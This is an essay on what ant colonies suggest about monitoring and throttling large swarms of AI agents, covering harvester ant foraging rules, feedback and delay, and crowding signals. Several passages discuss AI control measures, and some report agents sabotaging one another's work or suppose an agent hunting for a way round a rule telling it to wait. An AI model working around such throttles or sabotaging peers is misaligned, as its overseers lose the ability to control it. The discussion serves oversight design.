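# Lessons from ant colonies for monitoring and throttling swarms of AI agents

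## LLM agent swarms and regulation without a controller

An ant colony adjusts how many workers forage, and which workers do which job, without any ant in charge. Engineers have borrowed from this for decades to route telecommunication traffic and steer groups of robots. Companies now run thousands of AI agents, and Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, describes the frontier of AI as what a colony of models can accomplish together. If the comparison holds, some of what biologists know about how colonies speed up and slow down might help people monitor a large group of agents and throttle it when necessary.

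### Agents, swarms and leads

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in response to text. An LLM agent is such a model using tools in a loop to pursue a task with little human input. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide the loop into three steps. The model plans, acts through a tool, such as by running a command or editing a file, and observes the outcome, then repeats the loop. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. The harness can also make the agent wait for approval at a checkpoint, so it is the natural place to slow or stop a single agent.

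Several agents form a system once one of them can affect what another does or knows. Reading and writing the same files is enough, even if they never send each other messages. Reid and colleagues note that office agents working for different people in one firm may already interact this way through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

"Agent swarm" often means only many AI agents working in parallel, as it does in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026). The comparison with ants needs a narrower definition: many LLM agents working at once in a shared environment without a central controller, meaning a single program or person that sees the whole system and directs each agent.

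A team of 1,000 agents that the AI company Anthropic ran in 2026 had something closer to a controller. The team reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead agent and 999 helpers. The prompt told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead. Someone who wanted to slow that team could, in principle, start by telling the lead to assign less work, which isn't possible in a swarm without a lead.

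Many real systems fall somewhere in between. The agents in the Fermat team also claimed tasks and left notes for one another in a shared database. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much smaller team of 16 agents that worked on one codebase without active human intervention.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a group of about 10,000 agents running at the same time. In September 2026, about 88 hours after the first agents started, they proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. Work on that problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and some 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. One of OpenAI's researchers put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI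 Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents did not run entirely on their own, since researchers gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems, and carried useful ideas from one group to the next. OpenAI does not say whether some agents led others inside the group of 10,000.

### Monitoring and throttling

People responsible for such a group have to monitor it and throttle it. Monitoring is knowing what the group is doing, and a monitor is a person or program that measures this, with or without the power to act on it. Throttling is slowing or stopping the group, and a throttle is a rule or device that limits how fast agents may start work or use a resource. Either can exist without the other, as with an electricity meter that can't cut the current or a fuse that doesn't record how much was used.

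The obvious way to monitor and throttle agents is to check every one, which a person can do for a handful. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, puts the limit at perhaps fewer than ten and wants large swarms outlawed. That figure is an opinion, but the size of OpenAI's run supports a low limit. If a token is about three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a pause would need more than 700 years to read the run's 130 billion tokens.

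Programs can review actions faster than people can. In the Fermat run, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every shell command and file edit before it took effect, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions separately. So checking agents one by one is feasible at a thousand agents. But every action needs a check, so the amount of checking grows with the number of agents multiplied by how much each one does. Checking an action before it takes effect also makes the agent wait.

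Harm can also arise from interactions between agents. The number of possible pairs grows from 45 with ten agents to 49,995,000 with 10,000, though most of those pairs may never interact. If a thousand agents each send a server one permitted request and the server collapses, no agent's record will contain a fault. Reid and colleagues note that failures of a group do not always break down into failures of its members, and Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that a group may lack safety properties that each member has. One agent's traffic can reveal little about the group's. In OpenAI's figures, the messages averaged about eight and a half a second over the 88 hours, but spread across 10,000 agents, that is roughly three an hour from each.

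According to Reid and colleagues, two further features of agents make human checking harder. Many agents may be built from one specification, so a single flaw appears in all of them at once. Agents also act at machine speed, so a failure can spread through the system before a person has dealt with the first alarm.

Ants are relevant here because no ant keeps track of the whole colony. Each ant responds to a few neighbours and the ground beneath it, and this need not take much more effort per ant as the colony grows.

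### How a colony works without orders

In Scientific American's *The Collective Wisdom of Ants*, Deborah Gordon, a Stanford University biologist who has studied harvester ants for decades, describes how an ant colony is organized. It consists of many sterile female workers and one or more fertile queens, which lay the eggs but have no authority. Neither queens nor workers can assess what the colony needs and issue instructions.

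Workers rely mostly on smell, which they detect with their antennae. Every ant has a greasy coating whose chemistry, in some species, changes with the conditions the ant works in. A harvester ant that forages in the desert sun smells different from one that stays in the nest, so when two ants touch, each learns roughly what work the other has been doing. Gordon and Michael Greene tested how much this contact conveys by coating small glass beads with extracts from ants that did particular tasks and putting the beads into nests. Changing how often ants met the beads was enough to change the colony's behaviour. The beads supplied only an odour, so the effect must have come from that odour and the rate of contact.

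Contact rate can also indicate how crowded a group is. Argentine ants search a small area thoroughly, on winding paths, when crowded and take straighter paths when spread out. Gordon suggests that they sense crowding through the number of antennal contacts they make.

In many species, an ant that finds food lays a trail of scent, called a pheromone, on its way back to the nest. As Mitchell (2005) describes in *Self-Awareness and Control in Decentralized Systems*, other ants that come across the trail are likely to follow it, especially if the scent is strong. Those that find food strengthen the trail on their return. Without reinforcement the scent dissipates, so the trails that exist at any moment, and their strengths, give a fairly accurate map of the food the colony has found.

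No ant has that map. Mitchell writes that such systems store information about their overall state as statistics spread over their members, and that outside observers find this information hard to extract. This limits what a colony can teach about monitoring, because a person responsible for 10,000 agents usually needs to know the total, while ants can get by without it.

### Feedback, delay and traces

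In positive feedback, more activity causes still more activity. For example, a microphone held too near its loudspeaker picks up its own amplified sound, and a hum grows into a howl. In negative feedback, more activity creates pressure to reduce it, as when a car park fills up and drivers who see the queue go elsewhere.

Recruitment is when active members draw others into the same activity, as when a few people start clapping at the end of a concert and the rest of the hall joins in. Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. For example, walkers who cut across a lawn wear a path, which attracts more walkers. A scent trail to food recruits ants by stigmergy, and it creates positive feedback because each ant that finds food adds scent. Evaporation counteracts this by weakening the trail, which lets the colony abandon a source that has run out.

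Delay is the time between a change and the response to it. It can cause overshoot, as when someone turns up a shower, feels no difference, turns it further and is scalded a few seconds later. Delay is most dangerous during positive feedback. If each agent in a swarm starts one new agent every minute, the swarm doubles every minute. A throttle meant to stop all new starts at 1,000 agents, but working from a count that is five minutes old, would let the swarm double five more times, to 32,000. With a one-minute delay, the swarm would stop at 2,000. In general, a limit L, a delay d and a doubling time T give a final size of L × 2^(d/T).

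Regulation also depends on what members do when they receive no signal. In the World Economic Forum's *Two lessons from ant colony organization*, Gordon distinguishes systems that stay idle unless something positive happens from systems that keep going unless something negative happens, and links the difference to the resources needed to run them. Desert harvester ants lose water on every trip, and they leave the nest only after meeting enough foragers that have returned with food. Turtle ants in the humid forests of western Mexico use few resources to forage, and they circulate along their trails until something stops them, such as an ant of another species. A single intruder pacing a branch can meet enough turtle ants to shut that branch of the trail.

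When messages go missing, a swarm with the first default winds down, while one with the second keeps running. An overseer who fears a runaway swarm has reason to prefer the first, although its agents will also sit idle whenever the signal fails for some harmless reason.

### What the members work for

Ants and agents differ most in their interests. Worker ants are sterile, so their genes reach the next generation through the new queens and males that their colony produces, and natural selection favours workers whose behaviour helps the colony. This selection acts on how colonies regulate work. Gordon's group used DNA from about 250 harvester ant colonies to match offspring colonies with their parents, and found that the colonies with offspring tended to be those that cut back foraging on hot, dry days. Workers' interests largely align, though not completely, because nestmates are not genetically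 identical and some colonies have several queens.

Nothing comparable ties LLM agents together. An agent's goal comes from whoever wrote its instructions, and two agents in one codebase may have incompatible goals. Sharing a model does not help much. Copies of one model resemble each other more closely than sister ants do, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that copies with incompatible goals sabotaged one another's work. In Anthropic's experience, agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, which is the situation in a swarm without a controller.

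The agents' goals may also conflict with the overseer's, a problem that has no counterpart in an ant colony. When Gordon cut through the vegetation that carried a turtle ant trail, the ants went back to the nearest junction and worked out a new path. This ability helps the colony, but it would be a serious problem in a swarm that an overseer had just cut off from a server. Signals between ants work because the receivers respond to them, whereas an agent told to finish quickly might read a rule that tells it to wait and then look for a way around it.

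### Choosing and reading the cases

Nine cases follow. Five come from insect colonies: foraging in harvester ants, the signals ants and bees use to slow recruitment, task switching, how rock ants gauge a group by counting encounters, and colonies whose regulation fails. The failures are included because a list of successes alone would make any analogy look stronger than it is. One case comes from the internet, where computers send less data when the network is congested. Two concern artificial swarms, and the last is a paper design for a throttle and a monitor, with the objections to it. In every case except that design, members act on what they can detect locally, and someone has observed or tested how the group behaves.

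A likeness between an ant colony and an agent swarm is a hypothesis, and a measurement in ants becomes evidence about agents only when someone gets a similar result with agents. For example, scent trails fade, while notes in a shared database stay until somebody deletes them, so giving notes an expiry date might keep agents from crowding onto stale tasks. An experimenter could test this by running two swarms on the same work, giving only one of them expiring notes, and comparing how much effort each wastes. Ants at a junction tend to take the path that smells strongest, but agents can copy a note before it expires, so expiry dates could fail for a reason that no study of ants would reveal.

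## Red harvester ants: foraging that runs only while food comes back

The red harvester ant (*Pogonomyrmex barbatus*) lives in the deserts of the American Southwest and eats seeds. Much of what biologists know about its foraging comes from one population near Rodeo, New Mexico, where Gordon's group has taken a census of the colonies every year since the 1980s. A colony has about 10,000 workers by its fifth year. It lives for 20 to 30 years, as long as its single queen, though each worker lives only about a year.

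### Spending water to gain water

Foragers lose water the whole time they are outside. Colonies get most of their water by metabolizing the fats in the seeds they eat, so the longer a forager takes to find a seed, the less net water the colony gains. In summer the foragers go out soon after sunrise and stop around noon, when the ground passes about 50°C.

Wind and floods scatter the seeds, so foragers have no rich patch to lead other ants to, and one ant can carry a seed home alone. Unlike many other species, harvester ants don't lay scent trails to food. The colony regulates how many ants are out, and each forager finds its own seed.

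A forager almost always searches until it finds a seed, then goes straight back to the nest. When food is plentiful, searches are short, so the rate at which foragers return is a rough measure of the food supply. The rate also drops when a horned lizard sits by the trail and eats passing foragers. Ants in the nest can't tell a seed shortage from a lizard by this rate alone, but sending out fewer foragers is a sensible response to either.

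### In the entrance chamber

Each morning a small group of workers, the patrollers, leaves the nest first and explores the mound and the ground around it. The day's foraging starts when the patrollers return safely, because the foragers meet them inside the nest (Pagliara, Gordon and Leonard, 2018, *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system*). After that, foragers returning with seeds stimulate other foragers to go out. They drop their seeds near the entrance, where the others are waiting, and are then available to go out again.

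Only foragers that return with food raise the rate at which others leave. Earlier tests found that the odours of foragers and seeds stimulate foraging together but not separately. A colony with heavy traffic but no food coming in would therefore slow down, even though a count of ants passing through the entrance would make it look busy.

Pinter-Wollman, Bala and colleagues (2013), in *Harvester ants use interactions to regulate forager activation and availability*, filmed these contacts in wild nests. They scraped away the soil over the entrance chamber, gave the ants two or three days to get used to an opaque ceiling, then replaced it with glass shaded by an umbrella. At three colonies they left a small pile of millet on the trail, which made foragers return faster. In one colony the return rate rose from 1.14 to 2.29 ants a second, and each outgoing forager's contacts rose from 1.43 to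 2.68 a second. A forager typically left 3 to 8 seconds after a marked rise in its contacts with returning foragers.

In a second experiment, they ran 22 trials at four colonies, catching returning foragers on the trail for either three or ten minutes and releasing them after the trial. When the interruption lasted more than four or five minutes, foragers waiting near the entrance went deeper into the nest, as they do when a lizard stays by the trail. This helps explain an earlier finding that foraging recovers quickly after a stop of less than five minutes but not after one of more than ten.

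Gordon (2025) argues in *Nest Entrance Architecture and the Regulation of Foraging Activity* that the shape of the nest also helps regulate foraging, with the entrance chamber working as a valve. In the 19 nest entrances Gordon excavated, the tunnels down from the surface were only one or two centimetres wide, and the chambers beside the entrance chamber did not connect with each other, so outgoing ants had to pass through the entrance chamber, where returning foragers arrive. Larger colonies add more of these narrow tunnels to the same chamber, which may make the rate of encounters between ants less variable than one wide tunnel would.

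Recent drought has dried and cracked the clay around some nest entrances. Gordon reports that this damage disrupts encounters between ants, and so disrupts the colony's ability to limit its water loss. Regulation by contact therefore needs a place where members reliably meet, and it can fail even when every ant responds to contact as before.

### The removal trials and the rule

Prabhakar, then a computer scientist and electrical engineer at Stanford, worked with Dektar and Gordon to turn this process into a short algorithm. For *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* (2012), they ran 62 trials at 13 colonies over two summers. In each trial, they filmed the trails for 20 minutes and kept returning foragers from reaching the nest during minutes 4 to 7. Departures fell while returns were blocked and recovered after a lag once returns resumed.

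Catching a returning forager removes a possible recruit as well as a stimulus, because the ant would soon have gone out again. Some of the fall in departures could therefore come from a shortage of ants, but a shortage is unlikely to explain all of it. Pinter-Wollman and colleagues saw waiting ants withdraw only after several minutes without returns, and the scented glass beads that Gordon and Greene put into nests changed the colony's behaviour without adding or removing any foragers.

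The algorithm divides time into equal slots and updates one number, the rate at which ants leave:

α(n) = max( α(n−1) − q·D(n−1) + c·A(n) − d, floor )

- α(n) is the departure rate in slot n, meaning the number of ants expected to leave during that slot. It starts at zero.
- A(n) is the number of foragers that return with food in slot n.
- D(n−1) is the number of ants that left in the slot before.
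- c is the amount by which each returning forager raises the rate.
- q is the amount by which each departure lowers it. Ants queue in a narrow tunnel, and after one leaves, the next takes time to reach a place where it can meet returning foragers.
- d is a decay that lowers the rate in every slot, because ants respond less once some time has passed since the last return.
- The floor is the lowest rate allowed, because a few ants leave even when none come back. "Max" means that the rule takes whichever is larger, the calculated rate or the floor.

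The actual number of departures, D(n), is random and follows a Poisson distribution with mean α(n). This distribution describes how many events occur when they happen independently at a given average rate. If α(n) is 0.8, often no ant or one ant leaves in that slot, and occasionally three do.

To test the rule, Prabhakar and colleagues fixed q at 0.05, d at zero and the floor at 0.01 ants a second, and fitted only c. For each trial, they used the recorded returns to simulate departures 200 times at each value of c they tried, from 0.01 to 0.25, and kept the value with the smallest average error. The relative error of these fits averaged 0.60 and ranged from 0.24 to 4.9, where zero is a perfect match. The rule therefore reproduces the fall and recovery of departures reasonably well in many trials and badly in a few.

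They also tested whether c stays the same across a colony's trials. When they simulated some of a colony's trials with a value of c taken from its others, the error changed by 15.5% on average. At low foraging rates, chance alone changed the error by 13% between runs, so reusing c made little difference beyond chance. At high rates, chance changed it by only 2.6%, so the evidence that c is stable is weaker there.

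Simulated departures followed returns more closely than real departures did. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the difference to factors the rule omits, such as each nest's structure, and note that weather also affects foraging. Because d was set to zero, we also cannot tell from the fit how much decay matters.

### A worked example

The rule is easier to follow in expected values, with the random number of departures replaced by its average, α. Take slots of one second, c and q both equal to 0.05, d equal to zero and a floor of 0.01. The rule becomes

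α(n) = 0.95·α(n−1) + 0.05·A(n)

as long as the result is above the floor. Each second, the departure rate moves 5% of the way towards the return rate. If 0.8 foragers return every second, departures settle at 0.8 a second, because at that point the returns add 0.04 and the departures take away 0.04.

If returns stop, the departure rate falls by 5% each second, from 0.8 to 0.76, then to 0.722, and so on. It reaches a tenth of its starting value after about 45 seconds and the floor after about 85. About 15 ants leave in those 85 seconds, compared with 68 if departures had continued at the old rate. Roughly α/q ants leave after the last success, so doubling q would halve that number, provided c also doubled to keep the normal rate the same.

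At the minimum rate, one ant leaves every 100 seconds. The colony risks little by sending so few, and once the lizard has gone, those ants can return with food and raise the rate again. If foragers immediately start returning at 0.8 a second, the departure rate recovers to 90% of its old level in about 45 seconds.

Setting the decay d above zero adds a minimum return rate for sustained foraging. With d equal to 0.01, the steady departure rate is (0.05 × 0.8 − 0.01)/0.05, or 0.6 a second, and departures can't stay above the floor if the return rate is below about 0.2 a second. The decay therefore suppresses foraging in a quiet colony but has little effect in a busy one.

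Because returns are random, the reliability of the signal also depends on the rate. Prabhakar and colleagues found that the gaps between returning ants before the removals fitted a Poisson process. At 0.8 returns a second, a five-second gap has a probability of only about 2%, so it is a fairly good sign that something has changed. At 0.17 a second, roughly the return rate in one of their quieter trials, the probability is 43%, so the same gap gives an ant very little information.

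Under this rule, once the rate has reached the floor, it recovers as fast after ten minutes without food as after three. Real colonies don't recover equally fast from both, because their waiting ants withdraw deeper into the nest. The formula describes foraging from moment to moment, and describing longer periods requires at least one more variable, the number of ants still waiting.

### Positive feedback and a default of staying in

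Contact with returning foragers creates positive feedback. Each ant that comes back with a seed makes others more likely to leave, and those ants stimulate more departures when they return. A colony reduces its foraging without any ant signaling another to stop.

Foraging slows between contacts. The stimulus from a contact wears off, each departure leaves fewer ants at the front of the queue, and a forager that meets no returning ants stays where it is. If food stops coming back for any reason, the colony therefore sends out fewer foragers, without the ants having to diagnose the problem or signal it to each other.

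*A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* describes a long absence of returns as a timeout, after which no more ants leave. The internet similarly slows its traffic when confirmations of delivery fail to arrive. The rule of Prabhakar and colleagues is more permissive because it sets a minimum rate, so a few ants keep leaving. Which rule is safer depends on the harm that could come from continuing at that rate. A colony can survive losing an ant every couple of minutes, but a single further attempt by an agent at a harmful action might do unacceptable damage.

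### What keeps foraging steady

The rule of Prabhakar and colleagues takes the returns filmed in each trial as a fixed input. In a living colony, however, the ants that leave now are the ants that return later, so without decay the rule could hold foraging steady only if c and q were exactly equal. Each return adds c and each departure subtracts q, so over a long period there are c/q departures for every return. If c/q is greater than one, every round of trips sends out more ants than the last until the colony runs out of foragers. If it is less than one, foraging shrinks to the floor.

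Pagliara and colleagues recorded foraging by real colonies at the Rodeo site in the summers of 2015 to 2017. They found that, after an early surge, the rates at which ants left and returned often became nearly equal and stayed so for tens of minutes to several hours. On one August morning in 2016, one colony held at about 0.25 ants a second and another at about 0.65. To explain this, they built a closed-loop model with three parts.

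The first part is a leaky integrator, which works like a bucket with a hole in it. Each returning forager adds a fixed amount to the stimulus on the waiting ants, and the stimulus drains away at a rate proportional to its level:

ds/dt = −s/τ + k·λ

Here s is the stimulus, λ is the stream of returning foragers, k is the amount each one adds, and τ sets how slowly the stimulus decays. A burst of returns raises the stimulus a lot, whereas the same number spread over a long period may never raise it much.

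The second part turns the stimulus into departures, using equations from the study of nerve cells. When the stimulus is low, the system doesn't fire. In a middle range it fires repeatedly, and each firing represents one ant leaving the nest. When the stimulus is very high, the system saturates and stops firing. Saturation represents the physical limits of the entrance: crowding reduces the share of returning foragers that each waiting ant meets, the tunnel can pass only so many ants, and replacements take minutes to climb from the deeper chambers. This negative feedback keeps the rate from growing without limit.

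The third part is a random delay that represents the search for a seed, after which each departing ant becomes a returning one.

How easily the waiting ants respond to contacts depends on a parameter that Pagliara and colleagues call volatility. Suppose only a few foragers are out. If volatility is high, each return triggers more than one departure, so foraging grows until saturation reduces this to one departure per return. The foraging rate then stays steady and recovers from small disturbances. If volatility is low, each return triggers at most one departure, and foraging stays near zero or falls towards it. Foraging cannot sustain itself below a critical volatility that lies between these two cases.

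Pagliara and colleagues showed that, with the parameters they chose, this critical value is below 0.5287. The number has no units and was not measured directly in ants, so applying it to anything else would be a mistake. More generally, a small change in how members respond to one another can make the difference between steady activity and none.

Another result is simpler and probably easier to apply to other systems. When foraging is steady, the average number of ants outside equals the departure rate multiplied by the average trip length. At 0.7 ants a second and five minutes a trip, the formula gives 210 ants, and a simulation with those values had about 230 outside. If trips become twice as long at the same departure rate, twice as many ants are out in the heat. A monitor that counted only departures would miss the increase.

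### Learning about the weather by going out

Temperature and humidity inside the nest stay constant during the foraging period, so an ant that has not yet gone out has no information about the day's weather. Pagliara and colleagues therefore gave their simulated foragers one volatility before the first trip and another after it. A trip into hot, dry air lowers an ant's volatility and makes it less likely to go out again. As more foragers complete a first trip, the colony's response depends less on the first volatility and more on the second.

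This produces an overshoot in the early morning. In one simulation of 500 ants, volatility started at 3 and dropped to 0.9 after a five-minute trip, and foraging rose quickly before falling back to about 0.7 ants a second. In another, of 600 ants, volatility started at 5 and dropped to 0.02 after a 15-minute trip, and the colony sent ants out and then stopped. Longer trips delayed the correction, so more ants left before it came.

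Some of the field records have the same shape. On 27 August 2015, when the temperature averaged 25.3°C and humidity 58%, one colony foraged at more than twice its rate on 31 August, when the averages were 26.8°C and 53%. Another colony went out on the dry morning of 1 September and was back in the nest by 11 o'clock without reaching a steady rate. Four days later, in cooler and much more humid weather, it reached a fairly high steady rate. The resemblance is qualitative. Pagliara and colleagues chose volatilities that gave curves like the recorded ones, which shows that the mechanism could produce the behaviour but not that ants use it.

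### Two stable states

A colony that has stopped foraging may also stay stopped after the cause has gone. *Identifying robustness in the regulation of collective foraging of ant colonies* (Udiani, Pinter-Wollman and Kang, 2014) models the numbers of foragers waiting, searching and returning. Its central quantity, R₀, is the average number of new foragers that one returning forager recruits when hardly any ants are active. R₀ is the product of how many ants wait in a quiet entrance chamber, how readily contact sends one out, the chance that this ant finds food before it dies, and how long it then keeps recruiting others.

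If R₀ is greater than one, foraging grows from a small start to a stable high level. If it is below a second, lower threshold, foraging dies out. For some parameter values, R₀ can fall between the two thresholds, where foraging and not foraging are both stable and the outcome depends on how many ants are already active.

The reason is that, in this model, returning ants both send waiting ants out and keep others from retiring into the deeper nest. A busy colony therefore has more recruits ready than a quiet one, and can keep foraging in conditions under which the quiet one would never start. If an interruption pushes the number of active ants below a critical level, the colony switches to the quiet state. Better conditions may then fail to restart foraging, which would fit the colony's slow recovery from long stops. The colony gets a new start when patrollers go out the next morning, and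 an agent swarm under a similar throttle would also need some way to restart.

The evidence for two states is weaker than the argument for them. Udiani and colleagues fitted their model to the removal trials of Pinter-Wollman and colleagues. For one colony, the results fell in the two-state range after both three-minute and ten-minute removals, but the fits gave R₀ as 0.03 and 0.52 respectively, a large discrepancy for a single colony. Several of the underlying parameters also had standard deviations larger than their estimates. The model treats ants as a smooth flow, which works for hundreds of foragers but is least reliable when only a few are active, and that is when a colony would tip from one state to the other.

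### Colonies that hold back on dry days

Colonies respond differently to dry weather. Gordon, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss*, counted foragers on 7 to 11 days each August in five years between 2016 and 2021. Of the 93 colonies they observed in at least two of those years, 35 (38%) reduced foraging by at least 20% on the driest days in most of the years observed. Another 22 (24%) did so in less than a third of their years or never, and some colonies foraged more when it was dry.

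The exact proportions depend on the definition. When Gordon and colleagues instead counted colonies that reduced foraging by more than the year's median, 27 qualified, and only 19 met both definitions. Each year's comparison also used only two or three dry days and as many humid ones.

The humidity at which colonies cut back foraging differed between years. In 2018, a humid summer, many colonies reduced foraging when the day's maximum humidity was about 70%. In 2016, foraging was still high at 70% and fell only at 30 to 40%. The ants seem to respond to how dry a day is compared with others that year, so a limit based on one summer's figures would have failed in the other.

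Differences between colonies persist even though workers live for about a year. A colony that holds back on foraging one summer tends to do so in later summers, with a new generation of foragers. This suggests that workers inherit the tendency from the queen and her mates. Offspring colonies also resemble their parent colonies in how they regulate foraging.

One possible mechanism involves dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Friedman, Pilko and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Dopamine in the Collective Regulation of Foraging*, fed dopamine to foragers from nine colonies and compared them with untreated nestmates in the field. The dose more than doubled the dopamine in an ant's brain. Treated ants made 20.5% more trips in 2016 and 10.3% more in 2017. Ants given a substance known to block dopamine production in insects made 19.1% fewer trips, although the experimenters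 did not confirm that it lowered dopamine in these ants.

The colonies that reduced foraging most in dry conditions responded most strongly to extra dopamine. In *The role of dopamine in foraging decisions in social insects*, Ye, Kamhi and Gordon (2025) interpret this to mean that dopamine can override an ant's caution about water loss. If so, dopamine would roughly correspond to volatility in Pagliara and colleagues' model, since both are internal to the ant and change how it responds to the same contacts.

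Two results fit poorly with that interpretation. A colony's response to dopamine in 2016 did not predict its response in 2017, although a lasting trait should be similar from year to year. The natural ratio of dopamine to serotonin in foragers' brains also did not predict how strongly a colony cut back. The experiments are good evidence that dopamine affects how often a harvester ant forages, but much weaker evidence that it explains why colonies differ. Ye and colleagues are still investigating whether cautious colonies have less dopamine.

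### Whether restraint pays

In the DNA study that Gordon reported in 2013, the colonies that stayed in on dry days were the ones that tended to have offspring, even though staying in meant giving up food. Gordon explains in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* (2016) that success was measured by the number of new colonies a colony's daughters had founded.

Counting descendants is a far better test of how well a colony is doing than assuming that more food means more success. But the analysis followed only daughters, because each queen mates with many males and the group did not track the sons' offspring. The group also did not randomly assign colonies to hold back or keep foraging, so whatever makes a colony cautious could also affect its reproduction in other ways.

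*The physiology of forager hydration and variation among harvester ant (Pogonomyrmex barbatus) colonies* later found one such difference, in how well foragers tolerate drying out. Foragers from colonies with offspring lost water faster and died sooner than those from colonies without, and foragers from colonies that foraged less on dry days also tolerated drying less well. The colonies that gained from staying in were therefore the ones whose foragers were at greater risk outside. A colony with hardier foragers might gain less from the same restraint.

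The advantage may not last. Gordon's result comes from early in a drought that began around 2000 and has since become the region's most severe in 1,200 years. Less rain means fewer seeds, so a colony now needs more ground to survive. Gordon and colleagues warn that colonies that forage less on dry days may not be able to store enough food, especially if their neighbours keep foraging.

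## Crowding and stop signals: how ants and bees slow recruitment

A harvester ant colony forages less when the stimulus to go out wears off. In some other insects, activity produces something that suppresses it, such as a crowd at the food or a signal from a nestmate.

Withdrawing a stimulus works only as fast as the stimulus fades, but an inhibitory signal can act while it is still strong. Inhibitory signals matter most in species that recruit nestmates to particular places, because recruitment can keep workers at a poor site after a better one appears. Harvester ants have little need of them because each forager finds its own seed.

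### Crowding in black garden ants

Black garden ants (*Lasius niger*) lay scent trails to sugary food. In a classic laboratory experiment, colonies that had started on a poor feeder could not switch to a better one that appeared later. *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* (Grüter, Schürch and colleagues, 2012) tested whether crowding would let colonies switch.

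Six ant colonies of 2,400 to 4,700 workers foraged on a T-shaped path with a feeder at the end of each arm. The ants drank through small holes, each with room for about eight ants, so the number of holes determined how crowded a feeder became. With one hole per feeder, the ants split almost evenly, and the feeder that was busier after five minutes averaged 51% of them over the trial. With 27 holes per feeder, it averaged 63%. In 11 of the 12 trials with 9 or 27 holes per feeder, the feeder that was busier early on also had more ants over the full two hours.

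In a second experiment, the colonies had one feeder for 15 minutes before a second appeared with three times as many holes. When the first feeder had a single hole, most foragers moved to the new one within ten minutes on average. When it had nine holes, most stayed, even though the new feeder had 27.

The ants switched feeders because some of them failed to get food. Ants that found no room at the feeder left without food, and they were about 3.2 times as likely as full ants to walk towards the other feeder instead of going home. Evaporation cannot explain the switch, because trail scent in this species lasts at least 40 to 60 minutes and the ants kept laying it. In a simulation of the same set-up, most ants were at the better feeder after 1,115 seconds, but its trail did not become the stronger one until 1,374 seconds. The simulated colonies could switch even when the old trail never faded,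 although faster evaporation sped up the switch.

This complicates the idea of giving agents' notes an expiry date. If agents that fail at a task look elsewhere, they may abandon it while notes recommending it remain. Expiry may matter more when agents never fail at the task.

Crowding helps only if a colony has enough foragers to fill the feeder. In the simulation, colonies with fewer than about 150 foragers did not crowd even the smallest feeder enough to cause a switch. When the first feeder had room for 72 ants, a colony needed more than about 2,000 foragers to switch. Distance also mattered, because the simulated ants searched at random after being turned away. A colony of 500 foragers no longer switched when the feeders were about two metres apart.

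In a 2013 study summarized by the University of Sussex, Czaczkes, Grüter and Ratnieks found that ants lay less scent when a trail gets crowded. They varied the trail's width and the number of ants on it, and the number of ants laying scent fell 5.6-fold from the least to the most crowded conditions. They also put glass beads coated with nestmates' odour on the trail, much as Gordon and Greene had done in harvester ant nests. After meeting ten beads over 20 centimetres, a forager was 45% less likely to lay scent.

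When ants lay less scent, the trail weakens gradually because the scent already on the path takes time to fade. In Grüter and colleagues' simulation, a trail loses 0.4% of its scent each second, so it would halve in about three minutes if no ant added more. If every ant on such a trail suddenly laid 45% less, the trail would take about three minutes to fall halfway to its new strength.

Crowding can also change which route a colony uses. *Collective decisions in ants when foraging under crowded conditions* describes *Lasius niger* colonies that had to cross a bridge with a wide branch and a narrow one. Under heavy traffic, the colonies always ended up using the wide branch, even when it was longer.

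### A "no entry" scent

Pharaoh's ants (*Monomorium pharaonis*) turn nestmates back more directly, by marking unrewarding branches of a trail with a repellent scent (Robinson, Jackson and colleagues, 2005, *Insect communication*). According to *The Bayesian superorganism*, theorists had predicted that such a signal would be useful before anyone found one. The species also has two attractive trail scents, one that marks the general network for days and one that fades within minutes unless ants renew it.

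The repellent is strongest just past a fork, on the side without food. Ants detect it from up to 30 millimetres away and begin to zigzag, which may help them find the right branch. Because ants encounter the repellent where they choose a branch, the rest of the empty branch needs little or none.

Robinson, Green and colleagues (2008), in *Decay rates of attractive and repellent pheromones in an ant foraging trail network*, measured how strongly the repellent scent diverts ants and for how long. They let one colony forage on a Y-shaped path with food on one branch, then cut a one-centimetre square of paper from the empty branch, three millimetres past the fork. They placed the square on one branch of a fork used by a second colony, and put paper from elsewhere in the first colony's arena on the other branch. They counted how many ants took each branch, brushing each ant off after it chose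 so that it couldn't add scent. In separate trials, they measured the short-lived attractive scent.

The attractive scent affected the ants' choices for 33 minutes and the repellent scent for 78. At the start, ants with no other preference between branches would have taken the attractive one about 75% of the time and avoided the repellent one about 99% of the time. Robinson and colleagues repeated the test with paper from forks that had never led to food, to check that paper from a fork isn't repellent in itself. The ants did not avoid it.

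The comparison probably exaggerates the repellent's advantage. Robinson and colleagues based the repellent figures on 11 of 24 trials, those in which ants clearly avoided the marked paper at the outset. They excluded the others because the piece of paper they cut may sometimes have missed the scent, but they did not filter the ten trials of the attractive scent in the same way. Selecting trials with a strong initial effect inflates the estimate of that effect. It also inflates the estimate of how long the repellent lasts, since the two scents' effects faded at about the same rate and the repellent's lasted longer only because it started stronger.

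Robinson and colleagues suggest that after the food runs out and the attractive scent fades, the remaining repellent may steer ants towards branches that recently had food without recruiting more ants to them.

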